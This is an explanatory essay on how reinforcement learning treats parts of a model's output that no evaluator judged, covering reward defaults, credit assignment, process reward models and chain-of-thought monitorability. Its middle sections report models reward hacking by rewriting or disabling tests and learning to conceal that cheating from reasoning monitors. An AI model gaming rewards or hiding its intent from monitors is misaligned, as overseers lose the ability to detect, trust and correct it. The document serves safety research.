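# How reward design treats the parts of an output that no one judged

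## What gets judged, what does not, and the four defaults

Companies train large language models in stages. A model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Later stages use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an output, a person or a program gives it a score, called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the version that became widely known with ChatGPT, bases the reward on people's judgments. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses automatic checks, such as comparing the last line of a mathematical solution with the known answer.

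In both versions, the evaluator usually judges only part of what the model wrote. A program may check only the last line of a twenty-page solution, and a paid annotator may decide after reading half of a response. Unjudged content is any part of the output that no human or automated evaluator assessed. It is still part of the output when the model is updated, so the training method needs a default, which is a way of treating content that has no judgment. Designers sometimes choose the default deliberately, but often it is a side effect of another choice.

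### How a score changes a model

The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic training loop. The policy samples one or more responses to a prompt, a scorer gives each a number, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's parameters. For a mathematics problem, the scorer can be a few lines of code. No such code exists for scoring helpfulness, so developers train a reward model instead. Annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns from many such choices to predict scores for responses nobody has compared.

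The raw score does not drive the update directly. What counts is the advantage, which is how much better or worse a response scored than the average for the same prompt. Suppose the policy makes four attempts at a problem and gets three right, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.75, so each right attempt has an advantage of +0.25 and the wrong one has −0.75. The policy gradient then changes the parameters $\theta$ according to

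$$\Delta\theta \propto A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is a token, $s_t$ is all the text before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make this token more likely after this text. The advantage $A_t$ sets how far to move, and a negative value reverses the direction. The formula has no term for whether anyone read the token.

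### Four reasons why content goes unjudged

Evaluators never see some parts of an output. A person grading a coding agent may see its final report but none of the commands it ran. A developer may show graders the answer and withhold the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a theoretical paper on RLHF with evaluators who see only part of what happens, models the human as forming a belief about the whole course of events from the visible part. The evaluator's judgment of the visible part may therefore already include a guess about the hidden part, before the training method applies any default of its own.

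Other content is in plain view, but people skip it. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text of 1,000 preference pairs and had 300 annotators uncover it with the mouse as they read, with three annotators per pair. Many decided before they had finished reading. On average, annotators skipped about 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, and the skipped words clustered near the ends. The responses were short, averaging under 150 words. Uncovering text with a mouse is an unnatural way to read, which could have increased or decreased skipping. De Langis and colleagues also found that annotators who agreed with each other had read no more of the text than those who disagreed. This is only mildly reassuring about skimming, because two people who both skip a bad ending can still agree with each other.

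An automated judge processes every token of a response but can still miss some of its content. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) inserted single errors at different positions in responses of different lengths. Judges that write out their verdict as text did better or worse depending on where the error was and how long the response was. Classifiers, which output only a number, held up better as responses got longer, though the position of the error still affected their performance.

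Labelling can also stop partway through a solution by design. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), annotators at OpenAI marked individual steps of mathematical solutions as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels. This is called process supervision, while outcome supervision judges only the final result. Lightman and colleagues supervised only up to the first incorrect step, for two reasons. First, this keeps the human effort about equal for the two kinds of supervision, because without an answer key, deciding whether a solution is correct already amounts to finding its first mistake. Second, it makes the comparison fairer, because labels beyond the first mistake would have increased the information advantage of process supervision. Neither reason has to do with the quality of the later steps.

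Finally, an evaluator can read a passage attentively and have no criterion that applies to it. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) prints the prompt for a judge model that supplied rewards during training. The prompt notes that the response may contain reasoning steps and instructs the judge to focus only on the final answer. Similarly, a judge using a grading rubric has no criterion for any quality the rubric leaves out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with rubric scores as the reward. Afterwards, a panel of three strong judge models preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% when judging without them.

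These reasons call for different remedies. More careful readers would help with skipped content but would do little about a missing criterion. In that medical run, the model that scored the rubrics agreed with the reference panel on about 92% of criteria, yet the quality of the responses still fell on everything except completeness. The same kind of text can also fall into different categories. Reasoning that a developer withholds from graders is hidden, whereas the reasoning shown to the *Beyond Reward Engineering* judge is visible but outside the criteria.

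### The four defaults

Under the zero default, unjudged content adds nothing to the reward. A rubric score works this way because a quality with no criterion has no term in the sum.

Under the inherited default, unjudged content receives the verdict given to another part or to the whole. *AutoPRM* (2024) gives an example from training process reward models (PRMs), which score each step of a solution. Annotators found the first significant error, and every later step got the label "incorrect" without anyone assessing it separately.

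The inferred default replaces the missing judgment with an estimate of it, usually from a model trained on judged examples.

The worst-case default gives unjudged content the lowest possible score. On a scale with only "correct" and "incorrect", it labels steps after a mistake the same way inheritance does, because the inherited verdict, "incorrect", is also the worst one available. The two defaults differ after a correct step, where inheritance labels the unjudged step "correct" and the worst-case default still labels it "incorrect".

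The data do not determine any of these choices. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) treats every step after an incorrect one as incorrect, but acknowledges that a later step need not depend on all the earlier ones and that the labelling is "up to inductive bias", meaning the designer's assumptions. It adds that, in the ideal case, the choice does not affect the score of a whole solution. That is correct, since one wrong step already makes the solution wrong, but it does not help anyone who wants to use the scores of individual steps. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols in biology, does not automatically treat unchanged steps after an error as erroneous.

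One project can also use different defaults at different stages. Lambert describes the usual code for training a PRM, which leaves positions without a label out of the calculation, so the reward model learns nothing from the steps after a first mistake. But the finished PRM of Lightman and colleagues uses an inferred default when it scores a new solution, giving every step a probability of being correct, including steps that follow a mistake.

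### A worked example

Suppose X and Y are responses to the same prompt, each with four parts. The true values of X's parts are +1, +1, −2 and 0, which total 0. Y's are +1, 0, +1 and +1, which total 3, so Y is better. The evaluator inspects only the first two parts of each response and judges them accurately, which gives X 2 points and Y 1. The defaults determine the scores of the other parts. In this example, the inherited default gives each unjudged part the average score of the inspected parts, which is 1 for X and 0.5 for Y. The worst-case default gives each unjudged part −2. The inferred default uses an estimator's scores, which are −1.5 and 0 for X's unjudged parts and +0.8 and +0.6 for Y's.

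| | X | Y | Ranked first | X after adding two uninspected parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True worth | 0 | 3 | Y | depends on the parts |
| Zero default | 2 | 1 | X | 2 |
| Inherited default | 4 | 2 | X | 6 |
| Worst-case default | −2 | −3 | X | −6 |
| Inferred default | 0.5 | 2.4 | Y | depends on the estimates |

Only the estimates put Y first, and they don't have to be very accurate to do so. Y's unseen parts are actually worth 4 points more than X's, and any estimate that puts them more than 1 point ahead gets the order right. An estimate that falls short of that does no better than the other defaults.

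The zero and worst-case defaults fail because each scores every unjudged part as a constant, $c$. If the inspected parts of a response earn $J$ and it has $u$ unjudged parts, its total is $J + cu$. When two responses have the same $u$, $cu$ is the same for both, so no value of $c$ can change which ranks first. The average verdict is not a constant, but inheriting it here doubles both totals, so the order still doesn't change.

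The cancellation carries through to training. If X and Y are the only two samples for the prompt, X's advantage is +0.5 and Y's is −0.5 under both the zero default and the worst case, so switching from one to the other to make the model more careful would not change the update. Inheritance gives +1 and −1, a bigger push in the same wrong direction, but algorithms that also divide advantages by the spread of scores within the group remove that difference. With the estimates, the advantages are −0.95 for X and +0.95 for Y.

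Constants begin to matter when the model can change how much goes unjudged. Suppose X gains two uninspected parts, as in the last column. Under the zero default, its total stays at 2 whatever the new parts contain. Under inheritance, the total rises to 6, which rewards following a strong opening with a long uninspected tail (a response whose inspected parts averaged below zero would lose points by doing this). Under the worst case, the total falls to −6. This puts X below Y, which is the correct order, but not because of what the new parts contain. Two excellent additions would have lowered X's total by the same 4 points, and Y would also have lost 4 points for adding them. The worst-case default discourages leaving parts uninspected, and whether that is good depends on whether the model can respond by making more of its output inspectable or only by writing less.

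All this assumes that the method adds up the scores of the parts. If it averages them instead, padding lowers X's score from 0.5 to 0.33 under the zero default and makes no difference under inheritance. With either method, a model could realistically add unjudged text by writing longer responses. If annotators skip mostly near the ends of responses, as de Langis and colleagues found, a longer response is likely to contain more text that nobody reads.

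### Reward and credit

The totals in the table are rewards for whole responses. They differ from the credit a part receives, which is the advantage that the update applies to that part's tokens. A part with no reward of its own can still receive a lot of credit.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, gives a clear example of an output with an unjudged part. For the version named R1-Zero, one reward checked whether the final answer was correct and another, with equal weight, checked the format, including whether the reasoning sat between the designated tags. Neither reward judged what the reasoning said. DeepSeek used no neural reward model on reasoning tasks because it considered such models prone to reward hacking, where the policy scores well without doing the task well. The model still came to reason at greater length on each problem over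 training, because rewarding correct answers also reinforced the reasoning that led to them.

An unjudged part of an output shares in the credit because several common algorithms give every token in a response the same advantage. This makes credit less precise as outputs get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, puts DeepSeek-R1's average at about 23,000 tokens per problem on a recent mathematics competition, with one verdict covering all of them. In one reported setup for software tasks, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such a run fails, a single wrong tool call on the third turn gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one final reward doesn't show which tokens were responsible for success or failure.

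Rewarding good answers can therefore reinforce bad reasoning. Lightman and colleagues note that checking only final answers gives full marks to solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty steps. When that score is the reward, training makes the faulty steps more likely along with the answer. Much the same happens with X. Under the zero default, its third part, with a true worth of −2, contributes nothing to the reward. X still scores higher than Y, so the whole response gets an advantage of +0.5, and the update makes the third part more likely to appear again.

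A value function predicts how much reward is still to come from a given point in the text, which allows finer-grained credit by letting the advantage differ from token to token. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and Frans, 2026) puts privileged information into the value model's prompt and reports that this makes credit more accurate and improves the policy faster. But a prediction of future reward is still not a judgment of the text. Zhang defines a step's causal credit as the difference in expected reward between that step and a substitute taken from the same restored state, and proves that a transcript and its outcome can be insufficient to determine even the sign of that difference.

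A developer who wants hidden reasoning to receive no credit, as well as no reward, also has to remove its tokens from the update. Even that may not isolate the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both it and the answer, so training pressure on one can change the other. This effect is called spillover.

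## Counting unjudged content as zero

The simplest argument for giving unjudged content no reward is that this avoids making up a verdict. An inherited verdict can be wrong about the part that receives it. An estimated verdict comes from a model that makes errors, and training tends to reinforce text that the model overrates, because that text earns extra reward. DeepSeek didn't use neural reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because of this risk. A policy can't exploit a zero in this way, since nothing it writes in the unjudged part changes that part's reward.

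Another argument, on which companies have built policy, applies mostly to chains of thought. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), developers treat the reasoning during reinforcement learning much like a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. They don't supervise the reasoning directly, and training changes it only through its contribution to a highly rewarded answer. It can therefore contain things that training punishes in the answer, including an intention to misbehave. If a model isn't rewarded for sounding responsible in its reasoning, people who read it are more likely to learn what the model is doing.

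OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) measures how much reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor catch cheating. GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, monitored a reasoning model during training on coding tasks that required passing a set of automatic tests. The reasoning model sometimes cheated by disabling or rewriting the tests, and it often wrote in its reasoning beforehand that it would do so. GPT-4o caught far more of the cheating when it could see the reasoning as well as the actions than when it saw only the actions.

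Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. They describe a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the reasoning did affect the reward. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the reward, the frequency of those words stayed roughly constant. This is close to a direct test of the argument, though it rests on only two runs.

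### A policy of leaving reasoning ungraded

In March 2025 OpenAI recommended that developers not put strong optimization pressure on the chains of thought of frontier reasoning models. It had found that an agent penalized for suspicious reasoning kept cheating in ways the monitor almost never caught. The recommendation has drawbacks. Unrestricted reasoning may break content policies, so a company that wants to show it to users needs a separate model to summarize or clean it. Light pressure on the reasoning also produced more capable and better-aligned models in OpenAI's experiments. But with such pressure, developers would find it hard to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent.

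The policy is still in place, at least as an aim. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls preserving monitorability, or how well a reader of the chain of thought can tell what the model is doing and why, a core research goal. But Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. OpenAI has had accidents too, which Redwood discusses in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. As a simple check, Redwood proposes changing only the reasoning in a sampled transcript and seeing whether the reward changes, which would mean the reasoning isn't being counted as zero.

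*Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) presents the safety training behind OpenAI's o-series reasoning models. The training supervised the reasoning in one stage and left it ungraded in the next. OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then put the relevant safety rules into the model's prompts, collected responses whose reasoning referred to those rules, filtered them with a reward model that also had access to the rules, and deleted the rules from the prompts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce these examples token by token, including the reasoning, so it learned to recall and apply the rules without having them in the prompt. OpenAI then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using scores from the same reward model.

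Halstead and Westover note that the reward model does not see the chain of thought in that last stage. The same was true in later training against scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own aims. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, published by the research organization FAR.AI, explains that the reinforcement learning stage rewarded only actions, because grading the reasoning risks teaching the model to trick the grader.

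Halstead and Westover also object that a model willing to lie about its reasoning will earn more reward in this stage than one that never does. Suppose the reward model prefers answers that report having weighed a certain rule. A dishonest model can always say it did, while an honest one can say so only when it is true, and the reward model has no way to check. Hiding the reasoning from the reward model therefore protects the reasoning from training pressure, but not the answer's claims about it. The argument seems right, but the ungraded reasoning would probably still show that the model hadn't weighed the rule, so a developer could catch the lie by reading it. Lowering the reward for a lie caught this way, however, would mean grading the reasoning.

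### The reference penalty

An unjudged token may get nothing from the evaluator and still get something from the training code. In standard RLHF, every token before the last has the reward

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

and the last token gets the same term plus the evaluator's score for the whole response. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from just before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ is a small number that sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.02$, a token to which the policy gives a probability of 0.5 and the reference model 0.05 costs about 0.046. A token that has become less likely than it was under the reference model earns a small bonus, but averaged over the policy's own outputs the total is never above zero. The average size of the penalty, before multiplying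 by $\beta$, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

The purpose is to stop the policy from wandering into strange text that happens to score well. For unjudged text the penalty has a more exact consequence. Write $x$ for the prompt, $z$ for the reasoning and $y$ for the answer, and let the score $R$ depend only on the answer. The policy that does best on score and penalty together is

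$$\pi^*(z, y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(z, y \mid x)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

For any given answer, the exponential factor is the same whatever the reasoning was, so it cancels:

$$\pi^*(z \mid x, y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, y)$$

At the optimum, training with a reference penalty changes how often the model gives each answer, but among outputs that end in the same answer, the mix of reasoning is the same as in the reference model. Real runs stop well short of this optimum. Still, it shows that counting unjudged content as zero amounts to preferring the reference model's habits when there is a reference penalty. After a procedure like deliberative alignment, those habits would include the reasoning that fine-tuning had taught.

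### Masking

Masking a token is different from giving it zero reward. A masked token drops out of the loss, the quantity that the optimizer minimizes, so its own advantage doesn't change the parameters. Developers commonly mask text that the model didn't write, such as web search results. A token with zero reward stays in the loss, and its advantage still depends on what the whole response earned, as happened with X's harmful third part in the earlier example. Masking that part would have prevented this, apart from any spillover.

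Since the reference penalty can have its own term in the loss, a developer can switch the two influences on and off separately:

| Treatment of the reasoning tokens | Share in the answer's advantage | Pull toward the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Zero reward, no penalty | Yes | No |
| Zero reward, with penalty | Yes | Yes |
| Masked from the advantage term only | No | Yes |
| Masked entirely | No | No |

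Masking all the reasoning gives up most of what reinforcement learning does for a reasoning model, even though it seems like a purer way to leave the reasoning alone. If its reasoning had been masked, R1-Zero would have had to learn only from its answer tokens.

### Illegible and vestigial reasoning

If a feature of the wording doesn't affect the score and isn't correlated with anything that does, the pushes toward it and away from it cancel out over many samples. But each batch is finite, so the wording can drift a little with each update, and without a reference penalty nothing in the reward corrects the drift.

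*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* evaluated how readable the reasoning of 14 models was. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then wrote a perfectly coherent final response. Claude models were notably more legible. Among models trained the same way, larger ones tended to be less legible, and harder questions made the reasoning less legible.

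This is roughly what one would expect if only the answer has to satisfy an evaluator. R1-Zero is the most informative case because its reasoning wasn't judged. The contrast with Claude is harder to interpret because Anthropic's training differs from DeepSeek's in many ways, and comparing the two companies can't show which difference made the reasoning readable.

The study tested whether the illegible text contributed to the model's performance by cutting the reasoning off at a legibility threshold and having the model continue from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%, so the text past the threshold probably does contribute. But the cut also removes any sensible reasoning that came later and leaves less reasoning overall, so the drop doesn't show that the garbled words themselves help. Cutting a legible chain at the same point might have lowered accuracy too. The study leaves several explanations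 open, including steganography (a hidden code inside ordinary-looking text), training artifacts, and vestigial tokens.

Vestigial reasoning is text that survives because it once accompanied high rewards, even though the model doesn't need it. Suppose a model has to approve or reject loan applications, and the unstated rule is to approve Canadians. Early in training, it happens to approve a Canadian after writing a paragraph about credit history, and the reward reinforces both the approval and the paragraph. Later, the model learns to use the applicant's nationality directly when it writes the answer, without needing to mention it. The paragraph then no longer affects the reward, so there is no pressure to drop it. In a test of this kind, a trained model mostly made the same decisions when it had to answer without a chain of thought.

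Under less intuitive rules, training can remove relevant reasoning as well as preserve useless text. Suppose the rule is to approve only applicants with a negative net income. Reasoning that mentions income will probably treat a high income as a reason to approve, which loses reward. Reasoning that never mentions income does better, so the update favours it. The model learns to omit the deciding factor, even though nobody graded its reasoning and there was no one to deceive. The zero default allows this because the reasoning still receives credit.

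A length penalty would remove some vestigial text, but it would also apply reward to the reasoning and could favour a compressed shorthand that is harder to read. Vestigial text also probably doesn't explain all the illegible reasoning. If the garbled passages were just left over, cutting them should have reduced performance only slightly, and 53% is a large drop even given the doubts about the cut.

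### Runs with and without the reference penalty

A small experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, suggests that using a reference penalty to prevent drift can make things worse.

The institute trained open-weight models on coding problems they solved less than 2% of the time. The prompt described weaknesses in the test environment and asked the model not to exploit them, but the reward was for passing the tests, plus a small reward for format. The models learned to cheat with or without the reference penalty. The main model, Olmo-3-32b, wrote reasoning that mostly matched its actions when trained without the penalty. Adding the penalty broke that match, and the model could then cheat without mentioning cheating in its reasoning.

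The main comparison used three runs with different random seeds. The institute also tested Qwen-2.5-32b, whose reasoning was often unfaithful without the penalty and unfaithful nearly 100% of the time with it. The experiments covered only three fixed exploits, and another language model judged whether the reasoning matched the behaviour. The effect is worth taking seriously in this setting, but these results don't show how common it is elsewhere.

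The cancellation in the formula above suggests how this could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference model announces an exploit in one attempt out of 10,000 and then uses it 90% of the time. In all other attempts it reasons innocently, but still uses the exploit once in 1,000. Silent exploits are then about eleven times as common as announced ones. The reward makes both kinds more frequent, but at the optimum their ratio is unchanged, so about 92% are silent. If the reference model used the exploit in only one of 100,000 innocent attempts, because it could hardly ever find it without reasoning about it, only about 10% would be silent. The share of silent exploits therefore depends heavily on whether the model needs to write out its reasoning in order to cheat. The institute tested several other models on known exploits and found that they could almost always come up with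 them without reasoning.

This explanation is incomplete. When the institute applied the penalty only to the output and not to the reasoning tokens, the rate of unfaithful reasoning roughly halved. Under the formula, it should have fallen much further, because announcing the exploit would have incurred no penalty and would have made the cheating answer depart less from the reference model. The penalty was also only about 2–3% of the total loss, so the runs may have been far from the optimum.

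Deducting 0.5 for unfaithful reasoning, when a successful hack earned 4, made the reasoning faithful again. This rewards the chain of thought directly, which OpenAI advises against, though here the reward favours disclosure. However, models that cheated and wrote about it behaved worse on separate tests of misalignment than models that cheated silently. In this setting, a developer who keeps the reasoning readable may get a model that has internalised the bad behaviour more deeply.

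### Drift and concealment

Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, at the scale of the time, did not materially reduce monitorability, but they warned that it could be fragile under other training procedures or further scaling. By September 2026, however, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it, though OpenAI had seen no evidence of steganography.

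OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies changes in monitorability using two imperfect proxies, how capable a model is without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Better next-token prediction and some architecture changes improve capability without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. Part of that has little to do with the default for unjudged content, since a model that can do a task without writing out its reasoning has less need to write it.

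None of these changes requires a reward for hiding. Suppose two outputs use the same exploit, but only one announces it. If the reasoning receives zero reward and there is no reference penalty, both outputs receive the same reward. If a monitor's objection to the reasoning lowers the reward, the silent output receives more, and training selects for silence. A reference penalty can also favor the silent output slightly, but only because the reference model seldom announces exploits, and this would happen even if nobody read the reasoning.

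A developer facing drift can therefore try to make the reasoning more informative without penalizing what it reveals. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards mutual information between the chain of thought and the output, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This stage needs no monitor or labels. Monitorability improved in all three test models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. This method gives up the zero default, since the reasoning now gets its own reward. But a model that announces an exploit and then uses it would score well, because its reasoning predicts what it does.

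## Letting unjudged parts share a verdict

The zero default leaves the quality of unjudged text out of the reward. Under inheritance, the evaluator's verdict on one part serves as a guess about the quality of the others. This guess takes little effort to produce. A program can check a final answer in milliseconds, while labeling the steps requires a person or another model to read the whole solution. Lightman and colleagues collected more than a million step labels for their dataset, PRM800K, before filtering.

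Some evidence also supports the guess, since a derivation with a serious mistake doesn't often reach the right answer by luck. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 solutions from a small Qwen model and judged the steps separately. They found that 81.8% of the steps were correct when the final answer was right, compared with 49.9% when it was wrong.

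These figures support inheritance less than they first seem to. Giving each step the verdict on its answer mislabels 1,972 of the 5,180 steps, or 38.1%. Calling every step correct, without checking any answers, would mislabel 1,980, only eight more. Most of inheritance's errors come from failed solutions, where it marks 1,622 correct steps as incorrect. Inheritance is of little use for labeling a particular step, but it works better when a learner can average over many solutions.

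### The same target for every token

An outcome reward model does this kind of averaging. It is a reward model trained only on whether whole solutions are right. In the version that Lightman and colleagues built, the model makes a prediction after every token of a solution, and the training target is the same each time: "correct" if the solution reached the right answer and "incorrect" if it didn't. The best possible prediction after token $a_t$ is therefore

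$$P(\text{right answer} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

A sound first step appears in both successful and failed solutions, so it receives both labels, and the prediction settles near the share of those solutions that succeed. An arithmetic slip mostly receives the label "incorrect". The average of these labels can come to resemble a judgment of the step, even though no one judged the step itself.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind found signs of this in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback* (2022). They trained an outcome reward model on grade-school word problems, using labels for whether the final answer was correct. The model agreed with those labels only 77% of the time, but with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time. They suspect that the model found it easier to learn to recognize correct steps than to work out the answer internally, and they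 warn that this may be specific to their domain.

Averaging deals with mistakes that lead to the right answer only by chance, but not with a mistake that regularly accompanies the right answer, since that step is labeled "correct" nearly every time. Lightman and colleagues measured part of this problem by training small reward models on identical sets of solutions. Models given one verdict per solution from an answer check did worst. Models did noticeably better when that single verdict came from a large PRM, which also failed solutions that reached the right answer through faulty steps. Models trained on a separate label for each step did best. So sharing one verdict across all steps loses information, and it loses more when the verdict depends only on the answer.

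Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, applies inheritance directly to the policy. In a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, every token of response $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{sd}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where sd is the standard deviation. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem, each in four steps of equal length:

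| Attempt | Steps | Answer | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All sound | Right | 1 | +1 |
| B | Third step unsound | Right | 1 | +1 |
| C | First two sound, third wrong | Wrong | 0 | −1 |
| D | First step wrong | Wrong | 0 | −1 |

The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Training reinforces B's unsound step as strongly as A's sound ones, and it penalizes C's two sound steps as strongly as D's opening mistake.

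If B had failed too, A's advantage would have been +1.73 and everyone else's −0.58. In general, the only success in a group of $G$ outputs gets an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is about 7.9 for the groups of 64 in *DeepSeekMath*. Rare successes on hard problems therefore get the largest advantages. They are probably also the successes most likely to be flukes, since a model that can't solve a problem properly can only get the right answer through luck or faulty reasoning.

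If all four attempts had failed, every advantage would have been zero. This happens often. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters initially earned no reward on 45.6% of the prompts in one mathematics dataset and 82.9% of those in a harder one.

Another way of assigning credit, called reward-to-go, gives each token only the rewards that arrive at or after it. *DeepSeekMath* does this when a process reward model (PRM) scores the steps, so a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones. The difference from ordinary GRPO shows in text after the last judged part. Suppose the model puts its answer in a box, the checker reads the box, and the model then adds two paragraphs of commentary. If the reward arrives at the box, reward-to-go gives the commentary no credit, while ordinary GRPO gives it the full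 advantage even though the commentary could not have changed the reward.

Most of that extra credit cancels out over many samples, apart from the kind of drift that the zero default also allows. The original GRPO formula also divides each response's contribution by its length, and the effect of this division doesn't cancel out. A wrong response with an advantage of −1 is penalized 0.002 per token if it has 500 tokens, but only 0.0005 per token if it has 2,000.

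### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Uesato and colleagues compared how often two models reached right answers through faulty steps. The first repeatedly generated solutions, kept those with the right final answer and retrained on them, so every step of a kept solution counted as good. The second learned from human-written solutions. The same outcome reward model then helped choose among 96 samples from each. Their final-answer error rates were similar, at 16.6% for the first model and 14.8% for the second.

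Their reasoning was less similar. Annotators found a mistake in the reasoning behind 12.4% of the first model's right answers, against 4.4% for the model that had learned from people, or 3.5% when a PRM chose the answers. These figures are noisy. The 12.4% becomes 2.1% if both annotators must agree on a mistake and 22.8% if one is enough. The second model also had human reasoning to imitate, so the gap isn't purely an effect of sharing the verdict.

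One result from the same study supports one way of letting parts inherit a verdict. The rate of faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when the outcome reward model, instead of the answer check, chose which solutions to retrain on. That reward model had learned only from shared verdicts, but it had averaged them over many solutions before choosing any.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) later studied harder problems in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on outcome rewards, and four annotators sorted 131 cases of right answers reached through bad reasoning into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero. In another 15, the error couldn't have affected the answer. Another 21 were "miracle steps", in which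 a correct result appears without derivation after confused or invalid work. In one solution, the model tries two pairs of functions, finds that both fail, writes down the right pair without deriving it, checks it for $n = 1$ and declares it the only solution.

Mang and colleagues then had the model answer without any reasoning and collected its top 64 answers for each problem. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. They think the model had probably memorized some of these answers in its first stage of training. If so, the main argument for inheritance fails in these cases, because a right answer isn't evidence that the steps were sound if the steps didn't produce it.

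Larger models reached right answers by unsound reasoning less often. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions on which the small model's reasoning was unsound every time it answered correctly. GPT-5 used unsound reasoning in 4 of its 29 right answers, and o4-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, in 12 of 25. This selection makes the rates much higher than they would be on ordinary questions. Both models date from 2025.

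Rewarding the model for its whole solution, scored against a rubric written for each problem, cut miracle steps by 71%. The rubrics were designed to penalize such flaws, so some drop was to be expected. But the share of problems from a 2024 competition that the model solved soundly at least once in 1,024 attempts also rose, from 26.7% to 62.6%.

In the sample from Xie and colleagues, half of the 388 solutions with right answers contained at least one wrong step. The step judgments found nothing wrong in 18 of the solutions with wrong answers, so they miss some errors. Similar misses among the solutions with right answers would make the true share higher. As a remedy, Xie and colleagues tried keeping GRPO's advantage for the answer and adding a separate term for each step, based on rubric items that a judge model had tied to that step. On a 2025 competition, the share of responses with a right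 answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%.

The comparison also shows a risk of sharing a richer verdict. An earlier method applied one rubric score to the whole response, and the rubric gave credit for visible effort such as rechecking. The model learned to rewrite and recheck its steps repeatedly, often without finishing, and did so in 48.1% of its responses. The new method's step terms reduced this to 26.5%. A step that no rubric item addresses still gets only the answer's advantage, so the new method reduces inheritance but doesn't eliminate it.

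### How PRM800K treats a mistake

Separate labels can replace a shared verdict only where someone has supplied them, and PRM800K has none after the first wrong step. After filtering, the dataset covers about 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Because Lightman and colleagues mostly chose convincing wrong solutions to label, only about 14% of them reach the correct answer.

Labelling didn't always stop at the first mistake. In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the data, annotators saw several possible continuations at each step and could write their own if all of them were bad. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if none were positive. Many solutions got stuck, either in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress, or in negative steps that needed constant correction. In the second phase, the model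 wrote whole solutions in advance, and annotators stopped at the first negative step.

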